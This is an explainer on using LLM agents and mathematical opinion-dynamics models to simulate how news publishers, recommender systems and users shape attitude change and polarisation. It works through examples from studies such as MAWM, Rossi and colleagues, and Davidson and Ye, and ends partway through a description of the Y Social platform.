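# Simulating attitude change with LLM agents: news publishers, recommender systems and users

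## Publishers, recommender and users as one feedback loop

Simulating attitude change with LLM agents is a method in computational social science. A researcher sets up an artificial social platform and uses large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to simulate its users and sometimes its news outlets. The researcher then records how the simulated users' opinions change as they read what a recommendation algorithm shows them. The method grew out of agent-based modelling, in which simple simulated individuals follow fixed rules and researchers study how the group behaves.

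Much of this work is about whether algorithmic feeds polarise people, which is hard to settle on real platforms. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Can We Fix Social Media?* that companies have restricted researchers' access to data, and that observing a platform cannot show how debate would have gone under a different algorithm. On a simulated platform, a researcher can change the algorithm and rerun the debate.

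### Once round the loop

Suppose a newspaper posts an article against a new tariff. The recommender, the program that scores posts and picks which ones each user sees, places it high in one reader's feed because she opened two articles on trade last week. She reads it and reposts it with a comment complaining about prices. The recommender records those actions and slightly raises its estimate of her interest in trade, so her next feed has more posts about trade and fewer about other topics. Her comment is now a post too, and it appears in other users' feeds. The newspaper's editors look at the traffic figures and commission another article on tariffs. At some point the reader may also change her mind about tariffs, but none of these steps requires it.

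In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) describes how readers' clicks shape later recommendations and how journalists adapt to what their audience does. Communication scholars drew an arrow from the audience back to the newsroom as early as 1957, but they made it a dotted line because this feedback was weak and indirect.

This kind of feedback loop does not necessarily escalate. Trilling compares it to a thermostat. When a reader gets too much sport, they lose interest and click on something else, so the click rate on sport falls and the recommender shows less of it. If every loop only reinforced itself, the standard filter-bubble account would imply that radicalisation should already be widespread. In a simulation, the designer decides whether users can get bored, so escalation may only reflect the designer's choice to leave boredom out.

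### Which links a study closes

Few simulations contain the whole circuit. Researchers cut it in different places, and what a study can find depends a good deal on where.

Researchers usually evaluate a recommender on a fixed log of past behaviour, where its suggestions cannot change what anyone does next. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead fed simulated shoppers' choices back into the recommender. In each cycle, the recommender offers every shopper a list, the shopper picks one item, and the pick joins the shopper's history. The researchers then retrain the recommender on the enlarged data before the next cycle. They ran 15 cycles, with 5,000 agents choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys. To illustrate how a feed could narrow, they describe a user who watches a few anime clips, gets more anime and watches that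 too, until after several rounds travel and science have gradually vanished from the feed.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) also omits the link from users' actions back to their feeds. At each of 20 steps, its 13,835 simulated Twitter users receive a fresh random sample of 40 real posts, so what a user likes at one step doesn't affect the feed at the next. That is reasonable for comparing ways of getting people to engage with news. Adding two news posts and moving them to the top of the feed raised engagement with news from 0.027 to about 1.6 actions per step. But the design cannot show a feed adapting to a user's habits over time.

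Many of these platforms leave out publishers or include them only as a stock of old headlines. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a language model writes competing versions of a social media post, 20 simulated readers choose between them, and the researchers train the model on the winner. The writer adapts to the audience, but there is no recommender. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender research, describes simulations that include both a recommender and agents representing content creators or merchants, who respond to feedback.

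Simulations also differ in how they treat users' attitudes. In *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), news agents keep a fixed editorial stance, while user agents answer a survey question at the end of every round, which records their opinions over time. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users post, repost and follow one another for 10,000 steps, but the model as described has no step at which their politics could change.

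| Study | Do users' actions change the ranking? | Do publishers react to the audience? | Can attitudes change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No, feeds are random | No, posts come from an archive | Not recorded |
| El and Zou | No recommender | Yes, through training | Not recorded |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, through retraining every cycle | No publishers | Tastes can; opinions not recorded |
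| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, through a user profile that changes every round | News agents read the feed but keep their stance | Yes, in the survey votes |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Yes, through reposts and follows | No, headlines come from an archive | No |

The feedback loop also works only if the recommender can learn about individual users from their behaviour. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) is a case study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found that agents' behaviour gives a recommender weaker personal signals than people's behaviour does. This may not hold for agents with detailed personas, but if it does, a simulation could understate how quickly a real feed narrows.

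### LLM agents, and why researchers wanted them

An LLM on its own takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, describe six levels ranging from this kind of model to whole simulated societies. In their account, a model becomes an agent when it has memory, goals and an environment to act in.

In each round on a simulated platform, the program assembles a prompt from the agent's persona, notes on what the agent has read and done, and the current feed. The model returns text, which the program treats as actions, such as liking a post, following an account or publishing a comment. The program adds these actions to the notes, and the next round begins. On Li and colleagues' platform, a single model call covers the entire feed of 40 posts, and the memory goes back five steps.

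The persona is a list of plain statements about who the agent is. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) build personas largely from real people's answers to the American National Election Studies, a survey run every four years. They print one persona in full, which describes a married, high-income, 32-year-old woman from California. She is a data analyst and strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, hates the NRA and likes wine tasting.

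They also describe a drawback of writing an agent's opinion as a sentence in a prompt. How much the opinion affects the agent's next move then depends on the language model, whereas a modeller who writes the opinion as a number can set its weight directly.

Researchers accepted that drawback because numerical opinion models leave so much out. These models represent each person's opinion as a number and calculate persuasion from those numbers, so two posts with the same stance are in effect the same post. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) tests how an LLM reader responds to two such posts. On a scale from −1 to +1, a sender at +0.6 praises remote work to recipients at −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. One version of the post is polite, and the other adds a sentence to the effect that anyone who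 disagrees isn't paying attention. The polite post moved recipients 0.23 toward the sender on average, while the rude one moved them only 0.06, and the share who moved toward the sender fell from 53% to 27%. The test shows that the language model responds to rudeness, but not whether it responds about as much as a person would.

Larooij and Törnberg give a broader version of the same reason: agents with simple decision rules can do little interpretation or dialogue, and political argument online involves a lot of both. They acknowledge that LLM agents are black boxes and slow to run, with a 500-agent run taking several hours.

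Studies with LLM agents still need numbers to report their results. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues give each agent one of 11 verbal descriptions of its stance, ask the model for an updated description, and convert that back into a number. Zhang and colleagues have each agent assign a probability to each answer option of a survey question.

In 2023, Park and colleagues populated a small virtual town, Smallville, with 25 generative agents. Zhang and colleagues treat this work as the pioneering example. The same year, Gao and colleagues presented *S³* (2023), a simulated social network in which an LLM updates each user's attitude, positive or negative, from the user's profile, history and incoming messages. Large platforms followed in 2024 with OASIS, which simulates Twitter and Reddit and, according to Michailidis and colleagues, can scale to millions of agents. Li and colleagues built their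 platform on OASIS.

### Measuring opinions and networks

The obvious thing to report is the average attitude, and movement in that average is opinion drift. An average of zero, however, describes a population of moderates and a population split between two extremes equally well. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore track two further quantities. For n users with opinions oᵢ and average opinion ō:

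- polarisation is the variance, (1/n) Σ (oᵢ − ō)²
- extremity is the average distance from the neutral point, (1/n) Σ |oᵢ|

Some small populations show how these differ.

| Population | Average | Variance | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone at +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half at 0, half at +1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The third row is especially relevant to news outlets. If an outlet wins a divided public over to one extreme view, the variance falls to zero. The public has depolarised by this measure, but the result is rather misleading because everyone now holds an extreme view.

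A common measure for networks is the E-I (external-internal) index, which is the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total number of ties. It runs from −1, where nobody has a tie outside their own group, to +1. If 8 of 100 follower ties cross party lines, the index is (8 − 92) / 100 = −0.84, the average that Larooij and Törnberg report over five runs. By comparison, Michailidis and colleagues cite a study of about 4,000 US legislators on Twitter in which 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, which gives an index of −0.57.

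The neutral value of the index depends on the relative sizes of the camps. If two camps are equal in size and people follow one another at random, about half of all ties cross between camps and the index is near 0. If one camp holds 90% of the population, random following produces only about 18% cross ties and an index of −0.64, even though no one prefers their own side.

None of these figures fully captures an echo chamber. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) defines one by homogeneity, segregation and reinforcement, and finds that existing measures barely account for reinforcement. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues do measure it, counting an exchange as reinforcing if the sender and reader are on the same side and the reader becomes more extreme, for instance moving from +0.4 to +0.6.

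### Exposure, network and attitude

Discussions of filter bubbles easily confuse what people see, whom they are connected with and what they think. This has made research on real platforms less clear too. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. They found that studies based on homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of the content people encounter across their wider media diet tend to challenge it. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things.

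A feed can narrow without changing a user's ties or opinions. The anime viewer may see only anime, follow nobody new, and keep the same opinion about tariffs. Even when opinions do change as a feed narrows, the two changes may be unrelated. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, agents from India, Japan and the United States discuss whether trade raises wages. By round 10, almost no foreign posts reach the Japanese agents, and their answers have drifted a little. But their answers change in nearly the same way in a run with no contact between countries from the start, so the gradual loss of foreign posts does not explain the drift.

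A network can also segregate without anyone changing their views. Larooij and Törnberg's agents sorted themselves into party blocs even though the model had no mechanism for changing their politics. The blocs did not depend on a narrow feed, since agents kept following their own party even when the researchers boosted posts from the opposing party and agents saw more of them.

Attitudes can also change while the network stays fixed. In the remote-work test, recipients shifted after one polite post from the other side, with no ranking and no change in ties. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also ran a population of 100 agents in which the recommender shows each post to four extra people without changing the network. Variance ended higher than with no recommender, even when the program picked those four by shared contacts and ignored their opinions. Much of the increase seems to come from the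 agents reading more posts. With the number of exposures held equal, the variance was 0.68 against 0.64, a small gap given that results differed by around 0.15 from run to run.

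## What mathematical models of the loop predict

Mathematical models of opinion change are decades older than LLM agents. They usually represent an opinion as a number between −1 and +1. Their formulas for updating it are simple enough that researchers can often work out where opinions will end up without running a simulation. The formulas also make it easy to check how much of a result comes from the feed and how much from the assumption about how persuasion works.

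### Three rules of persuasion

One of the earliest rules, the DeGroot model, is plain averaging:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j. Each person's weights, including the one they give themselves, add up to 1. For example, two users might start at +0.2 and −0.2, each giving their own opinion a weight of 3/4 and the other's 1/4. They move to +0.1 and −0.1 after one round and to +0.05 and −0.05 after two, and they keep approaching 0. Larger networks also reach consensus under well-understood conditions, according to *Countering Election Sway* (2025).

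People rarely agree that completely. The Friedkin-Johnsen model lets them keep some weight on the opinion they started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number λᵢ is the person's susceptibility. At 1 the rule is DeGroot averaging, and at 0 the person's opinion never changes. If both users above have a susceptibility of 0.8, their opinions settle at about +0.07 and −0.07, so part of the disagreement is permanent. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the starting opinion as innate and private, and the changing opinion as the one a person expresses.

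Bounded-confidence models add a cut-off. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch version, two people meet at random, and each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap between them, but only if that gap is smaller than a bound ε:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] if |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| < ε

In the Hegselmann-Krause version, everyone updates at once to the average of all the neighbours within the bound. In both versions, opinions collect into clusters. For Deffuant-Weisbuch opinions that start evenly spread from −1 to +1, *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) gives the approximate number of clusters as 1/ε, rounded down. This gives one cluster if ε is above a half, two if it is between a third and a half, and three or more if it is below a third. The two users in the example are 0.4 apart, so they meet in the middle if ε is 0.5 and never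 move if it is 0.3.

An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that went into it, so under all three rules, people who influence only one another can never become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. If a model built on these rules produces anyone more extreme than that, there must be another influence, such as articles that are more extreme than their readers.

### Two users and two publishers

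*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models one reader and a news recommender. Every article has a stance of +1 or −1. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of her first opinion, her current one and the article's stance. She clicks more often on articles that agree with her. For example, at an opinion of +0.2, she clicks on 60% of the +1 articles and 40% of the −1 articles. The recommender tracks the click rate for each stance and usually shows her the stance with the higher rate, but with a small probability it shows the other one.

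Rossi and colleagues deliberately made the reader's opinion shift whether or not she clicks. Since she gives equal weight to everything in her feed, any bias in her final opinion must have come through the recommender.

Now give the three weights some values:

next opinion = 0.2 × first opinion + 0.6 × current opinion + 0.2 × stance read

Two users start at +0.2 and −0.2, and two publishers are at +1 and −1. Suppose the feed always shows each user the nearer publisher. The first user moves from 0.20 to 0.36, then to 0.46 and 0.51, and settles at 0.60, where the formula produces no further change. The second user settles at −0.60. Variance rises ninefold, from 0.04 to 0.36, although neither user prefers extreme content.

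If the feed shows both publishers equally, the two users' opinions average +0.1 and −0.1 over time, closer together than they started. If every round includes both articles, the opinions settle at exactly those values and the variance falls to 0.01. If each round includes only one article, picked by coin toss, the opinions keep fluctuating, and a formula from *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) gives each a standard deviation of 0.25. A snapshot of a large population of such users, half from each starting point, would show a variance of about 0.07, higher than the original 0.04 even though the two groups have moved closer on average. So a balanced feed can look mildly polarising simply because people are reacting to whatever they read last.

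The one-sided feed gets more clicks, which gives the platform a reason to prefer it. If the recommender shows the less popular stance 5% of the time, the first user's opinion ends up at 0.55 on average and she clicks on about 75% of what she sees, compared with 50% for a random feed. Rossi and colleagues find that, in general, more randomness makes opinions milder but reduces clicks.

The recommender also has to learn which publisher is nearer to the user, and it can get this wrong. After a few unlucky rounds, the −1 publisher may have the better click rate with a user who started at +0.2. The feed then pulls her toward −1 until she does prefer that publisher, and she settles at around −0.35. In Rossi and colleagues' analysis, with these weights, anyone who starts between −0.9 and +0.9 can end up preferring either publisher.

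### The same feeds under other rules

Whether balanced feeds reduce polarisation depends on the formula for how readers respond to articles. The table below shows where the user who starts at +0.2 ends up when only that formula changes. The publishers and feeds are the same as in the example, with one article per round.

| How the reader responds | Feed shows the nearer publisher | Feed shows both equally |
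|---|---|---|
| Weights as above (0.2 first, 0.6 current, 0.2 article) | 0.6 | Around 0.1 |
| No weight on the first opinion (0.8 current, 0.2 article) | 1 | Around 0 |
| As in the row above, but ignores articles 0.5 or more away | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| As in the row above, but ignores articles only if they are 1 or more away | 1 | 1, at about half the speed |
| Weights as in the first row, but an opposing article pushes her away as strongly as a friendly one attracts her | 0.6 | 0.6 |

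Balance helps in the first two rows, and in the second it reduces polarisation from total to almost none. In the other three rows it has no effect on the final opinion. A reader who ignores any opinion 1 or more away from her own is influenced by the publisher at +1, which is 0.8 away, but not by the one at −1. She ends up at +1 even if the platform balances her feed.

Rossi and colleagues defend the averaging rule by citing in-person and online experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion. These experiments are decent evidence about conversation but weaker evidence about news, because a publisher with an opinion of +1 doesn't shift toward the reader's opinion, and the reader may not trust the publisher.

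### When individuals move and the population does not

So far, this section has measured a feed by its effect on the variance of opinions. Lanzetti and colleagues show that this can miss most of the change. Pagan and Lanzetti (2024) give an extreme example in a plain-language summary. If a population's opinions are spread evenly between −1 and +1 and everyone's opinion flips sign, the average person moves by 1, half the length of the scale, but the distribution does not change.

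Recommenders don't reverse people's opinions, so Lanzetti and colleagues looked for the same effect in a closed loop. The users in their model follow the same three-weight rule, but articles can take any stance. The recommender usually repeats the past article that the user liked most, and occasionally shows a random one.

The mathematics is simplest if the recommender keeps showing each user the first article it tried. Each user's opinion then settles at a fixed mixture of their first opinion and the article's stance. With weights of 0.2 on the first opinion, 0.6 on the current opinion and 0.2 on the article, the mixture is half and half. With no weight on the first opinion, users move all the way to the article's stance. In that case, if the articles' stances have the same distribution as the users' first opinions, the population's distribution of opinions doesn't change, but each user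 ends up with a view that the recommender drew at random. The average squared change is twice the variance of opinions, the same as if the opinions had been randomly reassigned among users.

The effect is completely hidden in the overall distribution of opinions only if users have almost no attachment to their first opinion. With the half-and-half mixture, individuals move less and the variance halves, so a survey would detect a change. In Lanzetti and colleagues' simulations, too, the mismatch between individual and overall change was clear when the first opinion had little or no weight, and it faded as that weight rose to 0.2. Polling the same people repeatedly could reveal an effect that polling new people each time would miss. Pagan and Lanzetti add that data for testing these predictions on real users are scarce.

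### More than two stances

Rossi and colleagues' reader became more extreme, while Lanzetti and colleagues' population could stay as it was. One difference is the choice of articles. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, turned that choice into a setting. Their model has 500 users of an endlessly scrolling video feed, with anything from 2 to 21 evenly spaced stances on offer. Each run lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round:

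1. The recommender picks one video for each user.
2. The user likes it, dislikes it or does neither, depending on how far its stance is from the user's own.
3. The user watches some fraction of it, more if the video is on the user's side, and especially if both are extreme.
4. The user's opinion moves toward the video in proportion to the time watched, with a 10% weight on the first opinion.
5. The recommender rescores every stance for that user, from the user's past likes and watch time and from its recent popularity with everyone.

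When videos took only the two extreme stances, users liked and watched over 90% of what they were shown, and polarisation rose steeply. With three to nine stances, polarisation fell as one video, often the neutral one, went viral and opinions gathered around it. With 11 or more stances, there was a video close to everyone's starting opinion, and little changed. In runs with 11 stances, polarisation rose when the recommender relied mainly on each user's history and fell when it relied mainly on popularity.

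The results also depended on the starting population. With 21 stances and a recommender that strongly favoured each user's past likes, polarisation rose by about a third in a population that began mostly neutral and fell somewhat in one that began in two camps. Davidson and Ye measure polarisation as the average distance from the mean opinion.

The calming effect of viral videos comes largely from step 3. The formula for watch time multiplies the user's opinion by the video's stance, so for a neutral video the product is zero and everyone, including extremists, watches exactly half. Someone with an opinion of +1 watches less than 1% of a video with a stance of −1. Neutral videos can therefore influence people whom opposing videos cannot, and watching them steadily would shrink any opinion to about 18% of its original size. Davidson and Ye list the fixed 50% as a limitation because it restricts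 engagement with neutral content. If real extremists scroll past neutral videos, much of the depolarisation would probably disappear. In a short conference paper, *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, they also say they would expect the population to radicalise if an extreme video went viral, though this never happened in their runs.

### Outlets that never move

None of these models gives publishers an independent role. The simplest way to add a publisher is to treat it as a person who influences others but never changes position. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (Pineda and Buendía, 2014) adds a single outlet of this kind to a bounded-confidence model and finds that a very strong outlet can win over fewer people than a weaker one. The strong outlet quickly draws everyone whose opinion is close enough to its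 own into a tight cluster around its position. The converts' opinions are then too far from those of the rest of the population to influence them.

Zheng and Porter use two outlets, at +M and −M. In each step, a randomly chosen person reads an outlet with probability 0.1 and otherwise meets another person under the bounded-confidence rule. People can read either outlet however far away it is, but they favour the nearer one. For example, someone at +0.2 picks the positive outlet 73% of the time.

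If the confidence bound is high enough, the public gathers into one large cluster near the centre. When M is above 0.4, that cluster then drifts to one side. Suppose the cluster is at +0.1 and the outlets are at ±0.5. The average article its members read has a stance of 0.12, which is more extreme than their own, so they move outward and read the positive outlet still more often. The drift stops at about 0.36. With outlets at ±0.3, the average article has a stance of 0.07, so the members move back towards the centre.

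The two outlets are equally strong and equally far from the centre, so chance decides which of them wins. The model has no recommender, and the readers' own preference for the nearer outlet closes the loop. Variance is a poor measure of the resulting shift, because most people still agree with one another while the whole public moves. In one very long run, a second cluster eventually formed on the other side. The threshold of 0.4 equals 2 divided by the steepness of the readers' preference, which Zheng and Porter set at 5, so it depends on that choice and is not a general property of media.

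### Creators who follow their audience

Outlets can also adapt. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users and creators as points on a sphere, where closer points are better matches. Users move toward creators they like and away from those they dislike. Creators do the same with the users who see their work.

Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and nobody adapts too fast, then from almost any starting state the system ends up in either one cluster or two exactly opposite ones. They count both outcomes as polarisation because both destroy variety, although variance would be near zero in a single cluster. The theorem does not give the time needed to reach either outcome.

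The models differ on whether a more varied feed helps. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader's opinion became less extreme when the feed was more random, and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) likewise proposes occasionally showing users content that differs from their opinion. In Lin and colleagues' model, mixing the feed makes things worse, because creators who each reach a cross-section of users respond to much the same audience and become alike. Narrow feeds give each creator a separate niche.

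They tested this with 50 creators and 100 users, scoring polarisation as 1 when all creators are identical or opposite. The score was 1.00 when any creator could appear in any feed, 0.50 when each user saw only the 10 best matches, and 0.27 when each saw only the best match. Small feeds kept the platform as a whole varied, but with 10 or fewer creators per feed, the variety in what any one user saw fell to practically zero.

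*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats recommendations as control signals chosen to minimise a stated cost. For some costs, the optimal policy does not guarantee stable opinions, and an optimal policy may not even exist.

### What the numbers leave out

These models don't represent wording or tone, so they would treat the polite and rude posts about remote work as the same. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, who ran that test, also found that LLM agents respond to differences between networks that the standard rules don't capture.

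The models also leave out topic. They apply the same weights to tariffs and vaccines unless the modeller changes them, and a story about a factory closure cannot affect anyone's view of tariffs unless someone first assigns the story a stance on tariffs.

Finally, the publishers in these models don't write anything. Zheng and Porter's outlets stay at one point on a line, and Lin and colleagues' creators move according to rules similar to those for users. None of them chooses which event to cover, decides what goes in the headline or responds to a rival's story.

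## How a simulation with news-organisation agents works

A news agent is an LLM agent that plays a news outlet. Unlike the publishers in the mathematical models, it writes its own articles. Its freedom depends on what the designers put in its prompt and what they let it read.

Zhang and colleagues describe one such simulation, MAWM (Multilingual Agent-based World Modeling). An earlier version came out in December 2025 as *MASim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Each run tracks how user agents, usually 100 of them, answer one survey question over 20 rounds. One question asks whether trade with other countries raises workers' wages, lowers them or makes no difference. News agents are optional, so the researchers can compare runs with and without them.

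### The warm-up round

Each user agent's persona is based on a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The persona includes the respondent's age, gender, education, occupation, marital status, religion, politics and social class, along with a country and a language. In the warm-up round, the agent writes a short bio and a first post about the survey question, then casts its first survey vote.

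The recommender uses the bio as its initial description of the user. One persona is a married, unemployed Hindu man of 42 who lives in India and leans center-right. The language model gave him a bio that opens with "Namaste" and mentions cricket and Indian recipes, none of which is in the persona. So some of the differences between users in the recommender's data are cultural details that the language model added.

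A news agent's profile contains only a language and an editorial stance, which is one of the survey's answer options. Given the stance "Increase" and Peruvian Spanish, the model invented a news portal called Comercio y Prosperidad (Trade and Prosperity) and described it as a leader in economic analysis. A news agent also publishes a first post stating its position.

### Reading, writing and voting

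In every later round, a user agent reads up to five posts, writes one of its own and votes. Before each step, it asks itself three questions and answers them in character. It keeps those notes only until the step ends.

One of the feeds that Zhang and colleagues print went to a 52-year-old Japanese executive. Four of the five posts came from other users, who all wrote that exports and imports should be balanced and the gains from trade shared fairly. The fifth, labelled "News Media", reported that trade was creating jobs and raising wages.

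The agent then writes short takeaways and gives each one an importance between 0 and 1. The executive's top takeaway was that sharing the gains fairly would raise wages. None of his five takeaways mentioned the article's main claim, that trade had created new jobs. The program rescales the importance values so that the top takeaway from each reading gets 1 and the bottom one gets 0. The agent therefore remembers the top takeaway from a dull feed as strongly as the top takeaway from a striking one.

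Takeaways go into long-term memory, but only three at a time return to the agent's prompt. The program picks the three with the highest memory scores:

memory score = 0.5 × importance + 0.5 × 0.9^d

Here d is the average of how many rounds ago the agent stored the takeaway and how many rounds ago it last used it. The executive's five takeaways had importance values of 1, 0.86, 0.57, 0.29 and 0. If every reading produced the same values, his three active memories would be the top takeaway from the current round (with a score of 1), the top one from the previous round (0.95) and the second one from the current round (0.93). The top takeaway from two rounds ago would score slightly too low to be included. So although the agents have a long-term memory, they may write and vote mostly based on the last two feeds.

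The program then puts the probabilities in the agent's survey vote through a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

recorded share of option c = exp(raw share of c / 0.25) / sum of exp(raw share / 0.25) over all options

For example, dividing raw shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.25 gives 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, whose exponentials are 11.02, 3.32 and 1.49. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives a recorded vote of about 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The divisor, 0.25, is called the temperature, and lower temperatures exaggerate differences more.

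| Raw vote | Recorded vote |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.29 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.70, 0.21, 0.09 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |

The formula affects how large a change of opinion looks. In one run, a 27-year-old American office manager's recorded share for "Increase" fell from 0.71 to 0.43 in a single round. Reversing the formula shows that her raw share fell from 0.6 to 0.4, so a drop of 0.20 was recorded as nearly 0.29. Each option's recorded share also depends on the raw shares of the other options. A South Korean restaurant owner's recorded share for "Increase" fell from 0.71 to 0.70 although her raw share stayed at 0.6, because she had moved 0.1 from "Decrease" to "No difference".

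The softmax changes only the vote the researchers record, which no later step uses. The agent stores no opinion between rounds, so it answers the question each time from its persona and its takeaways. This helps explain how the office manager's answer could change so much at once.

To plot attitudes over time, Zhang and colleagues turn each vote into a single score. For the trade question, "Increase" counts as 0, "No difference" as 1 and "Decrease" as 2, each weighted by its share of the vote. The restaurant owner's second vote gives 0.21 × 1 + 0.09 × 2, or about 0.40. A user split equally between the three answers and a user certain that trade makes no difference both score 1.

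### How the recommender ranks posts

An embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers, processes every bio and post. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they are in different languages. A user's profile starts as the list for their bio, and in each round it moves 10% of the way toward the list for their latest post:

profile(t) = 0.9 × profile(t − 1) + 0.1 × latest post

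After seven rounds, the bio still makes up 48% of the profile, and after 20 rounds it makes up 12%. The recommender then scores each post for each user:

post score = cosine similarity × 0.9^age

Cosine similarity measures how closely the post's list matches the user's profile. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated texts. Age is the number of rounds since the post appeared, so it is at least 1 when anyone reads the post.

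Suppose posts from a user's own country typically have a similarity of 0.9 with that user's profile, and foreign posts have 0.6.

| Post | Similarity | Age in rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Domestic | 0.9 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Foreign | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Domestic | 0.9 | 5 | 0.53 |

The new foreign post ranks above a domestic post only when the domestic post is at least five rounds old. In the run with India, Japan and the United States, 26 of the 100 users are Japanese, so each Japanese user has 25 compatriots, who each write one post per round. With the similarities in the table, 100 domestic posts from the last four rounds would rank ahead of the foreign one. The feed has only five places, so the foreign post would never appear, even though the formula does not include country. This probably explains much of why foreign posts almost vanished from the Japanese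 agents' feeds.

The program uses Google Translate to translate every post before showing it to a user who speaks another language, so the user can read it. The language difference therefore puts a post at a disadvantage only in the ranking.

The platform has no likes, clicks, reposts or follows. An agent's reading can affect its later feeds only by changing what it writes, since its own posts shift its profile. Those posts also enter the pool from which other users' feeds are drawn. Survey votes don't affect the ranking, so an agent that changes its vote but keeps writing the same way will get much the same feed. Rossi and colleagues' reader, by contrast, wrote nothing, and her clicks shaped her feed.

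### What the news agents can and cannot do

A news agent reads recommended posts and writes its article in a single step. It doesn't write down takeaways, and its only long-term memory is a list of its own recent articles. It doesn't vote in surveys. Its prompt tells it to reflect its editorial stance and to try to influence public attitudes.

This gives the publisher only partial feedback from its audience. The outlet can respond to what users write, but it receives no data on how many people its articles reached or persuaded, so it cannot adjust them to attract more attention. Its stance is also fixed, because Zhang and colleagues treat it as a controlled variable. They leave media bias and selective reporting to future work. Fixing the stance makes sense for an experiment on media influence, because if outlets and readers could both change their views, it would be hard to tell who had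 influenced whom.

In one printed example, from Zimbabwe, the survey question is whether a girl should honour her family's wishes about marriage even if she does not want to marry. A news agent with the stance "Strongly agree" called itself the Zimbabwe Times. The five users in its feed all wrote that the family's wishes matter but that the girl's happiness matters too. The outlet's next article barely addressed their views. It reused the headline formula, the wedding customs and much of the closing paragraph from its previous articles. It also described a visit to rural Masvingo again and quoted an elder there in nearly the same words as before, although the language model had made up both the visit and the elder.

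Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the agents' output from 1 to 5. The news articles averaged 2.4 for uniqueness in the Zimbabwe run and a little over 3 in the two trade runs, and they scored 5 for agreement with the outlet's stance in all three. The memory design seems a likely cause of the repetition, since a prompt full of an outlet's old articles also works as a template for the next one.

The outlets also have no events to report, such as factory closures or new tariffs. A news agent can draw only on its archive, its feed and the language model's training data, so its articles are essentially opinion pieces labelled as news. If users' attitudes shift after reading them, that is evidence about the effect of repeated one-sided argument and may not apply to reporting.

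### The guaranteed place in the feed

Ordinary posts appear only if they rank high enough, but every user sees at least one news item per round. Zhang and colleagues added this rule to make the feed resemble real social platforms. Each feed has five posts, so news makes up at least a fifth of what a user reads, which seems high. By comparison, Li and colleagues treated adding two news posts to a feed of 40 as an intervention.

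Each user reads at least 20 news items over 20 rounds. In the runs that test how users respond to news, each country has one outlet and no contact with other countries, so everything a user reads comes from the same outlet and takes the same side.

The rule matters most when the researchers compare news with ordinary users. In one experiment, they try to change Zimbabwean agents' views on marriage by adding either five Dutch outlets or 50 Dutch users. The outlets have more influence, but the rule guarantees them an audience in Zimbabwe, while the Dutch users' posts must compete with those of 100 Zimbabweans. The experiment therefore varies exposure as well as the kind of source. The researchers could have separated the two by also guaranteeing a place to one Dutch user's post per round.

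### Real outlets in a simulated feed

Researchers who invent news outlets can control exactly what those outlets argue. Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024) instead import real outlets in *Y Social*. Their platform, which Rossetti and colleagues also describe in a 2026 journal article, imitates services such as X and Mastodon. It comes with more than 600 RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles that many websites publish. The feeds cover international politics, science and pseudoscience, and each has a label for the outlet's political leaning.

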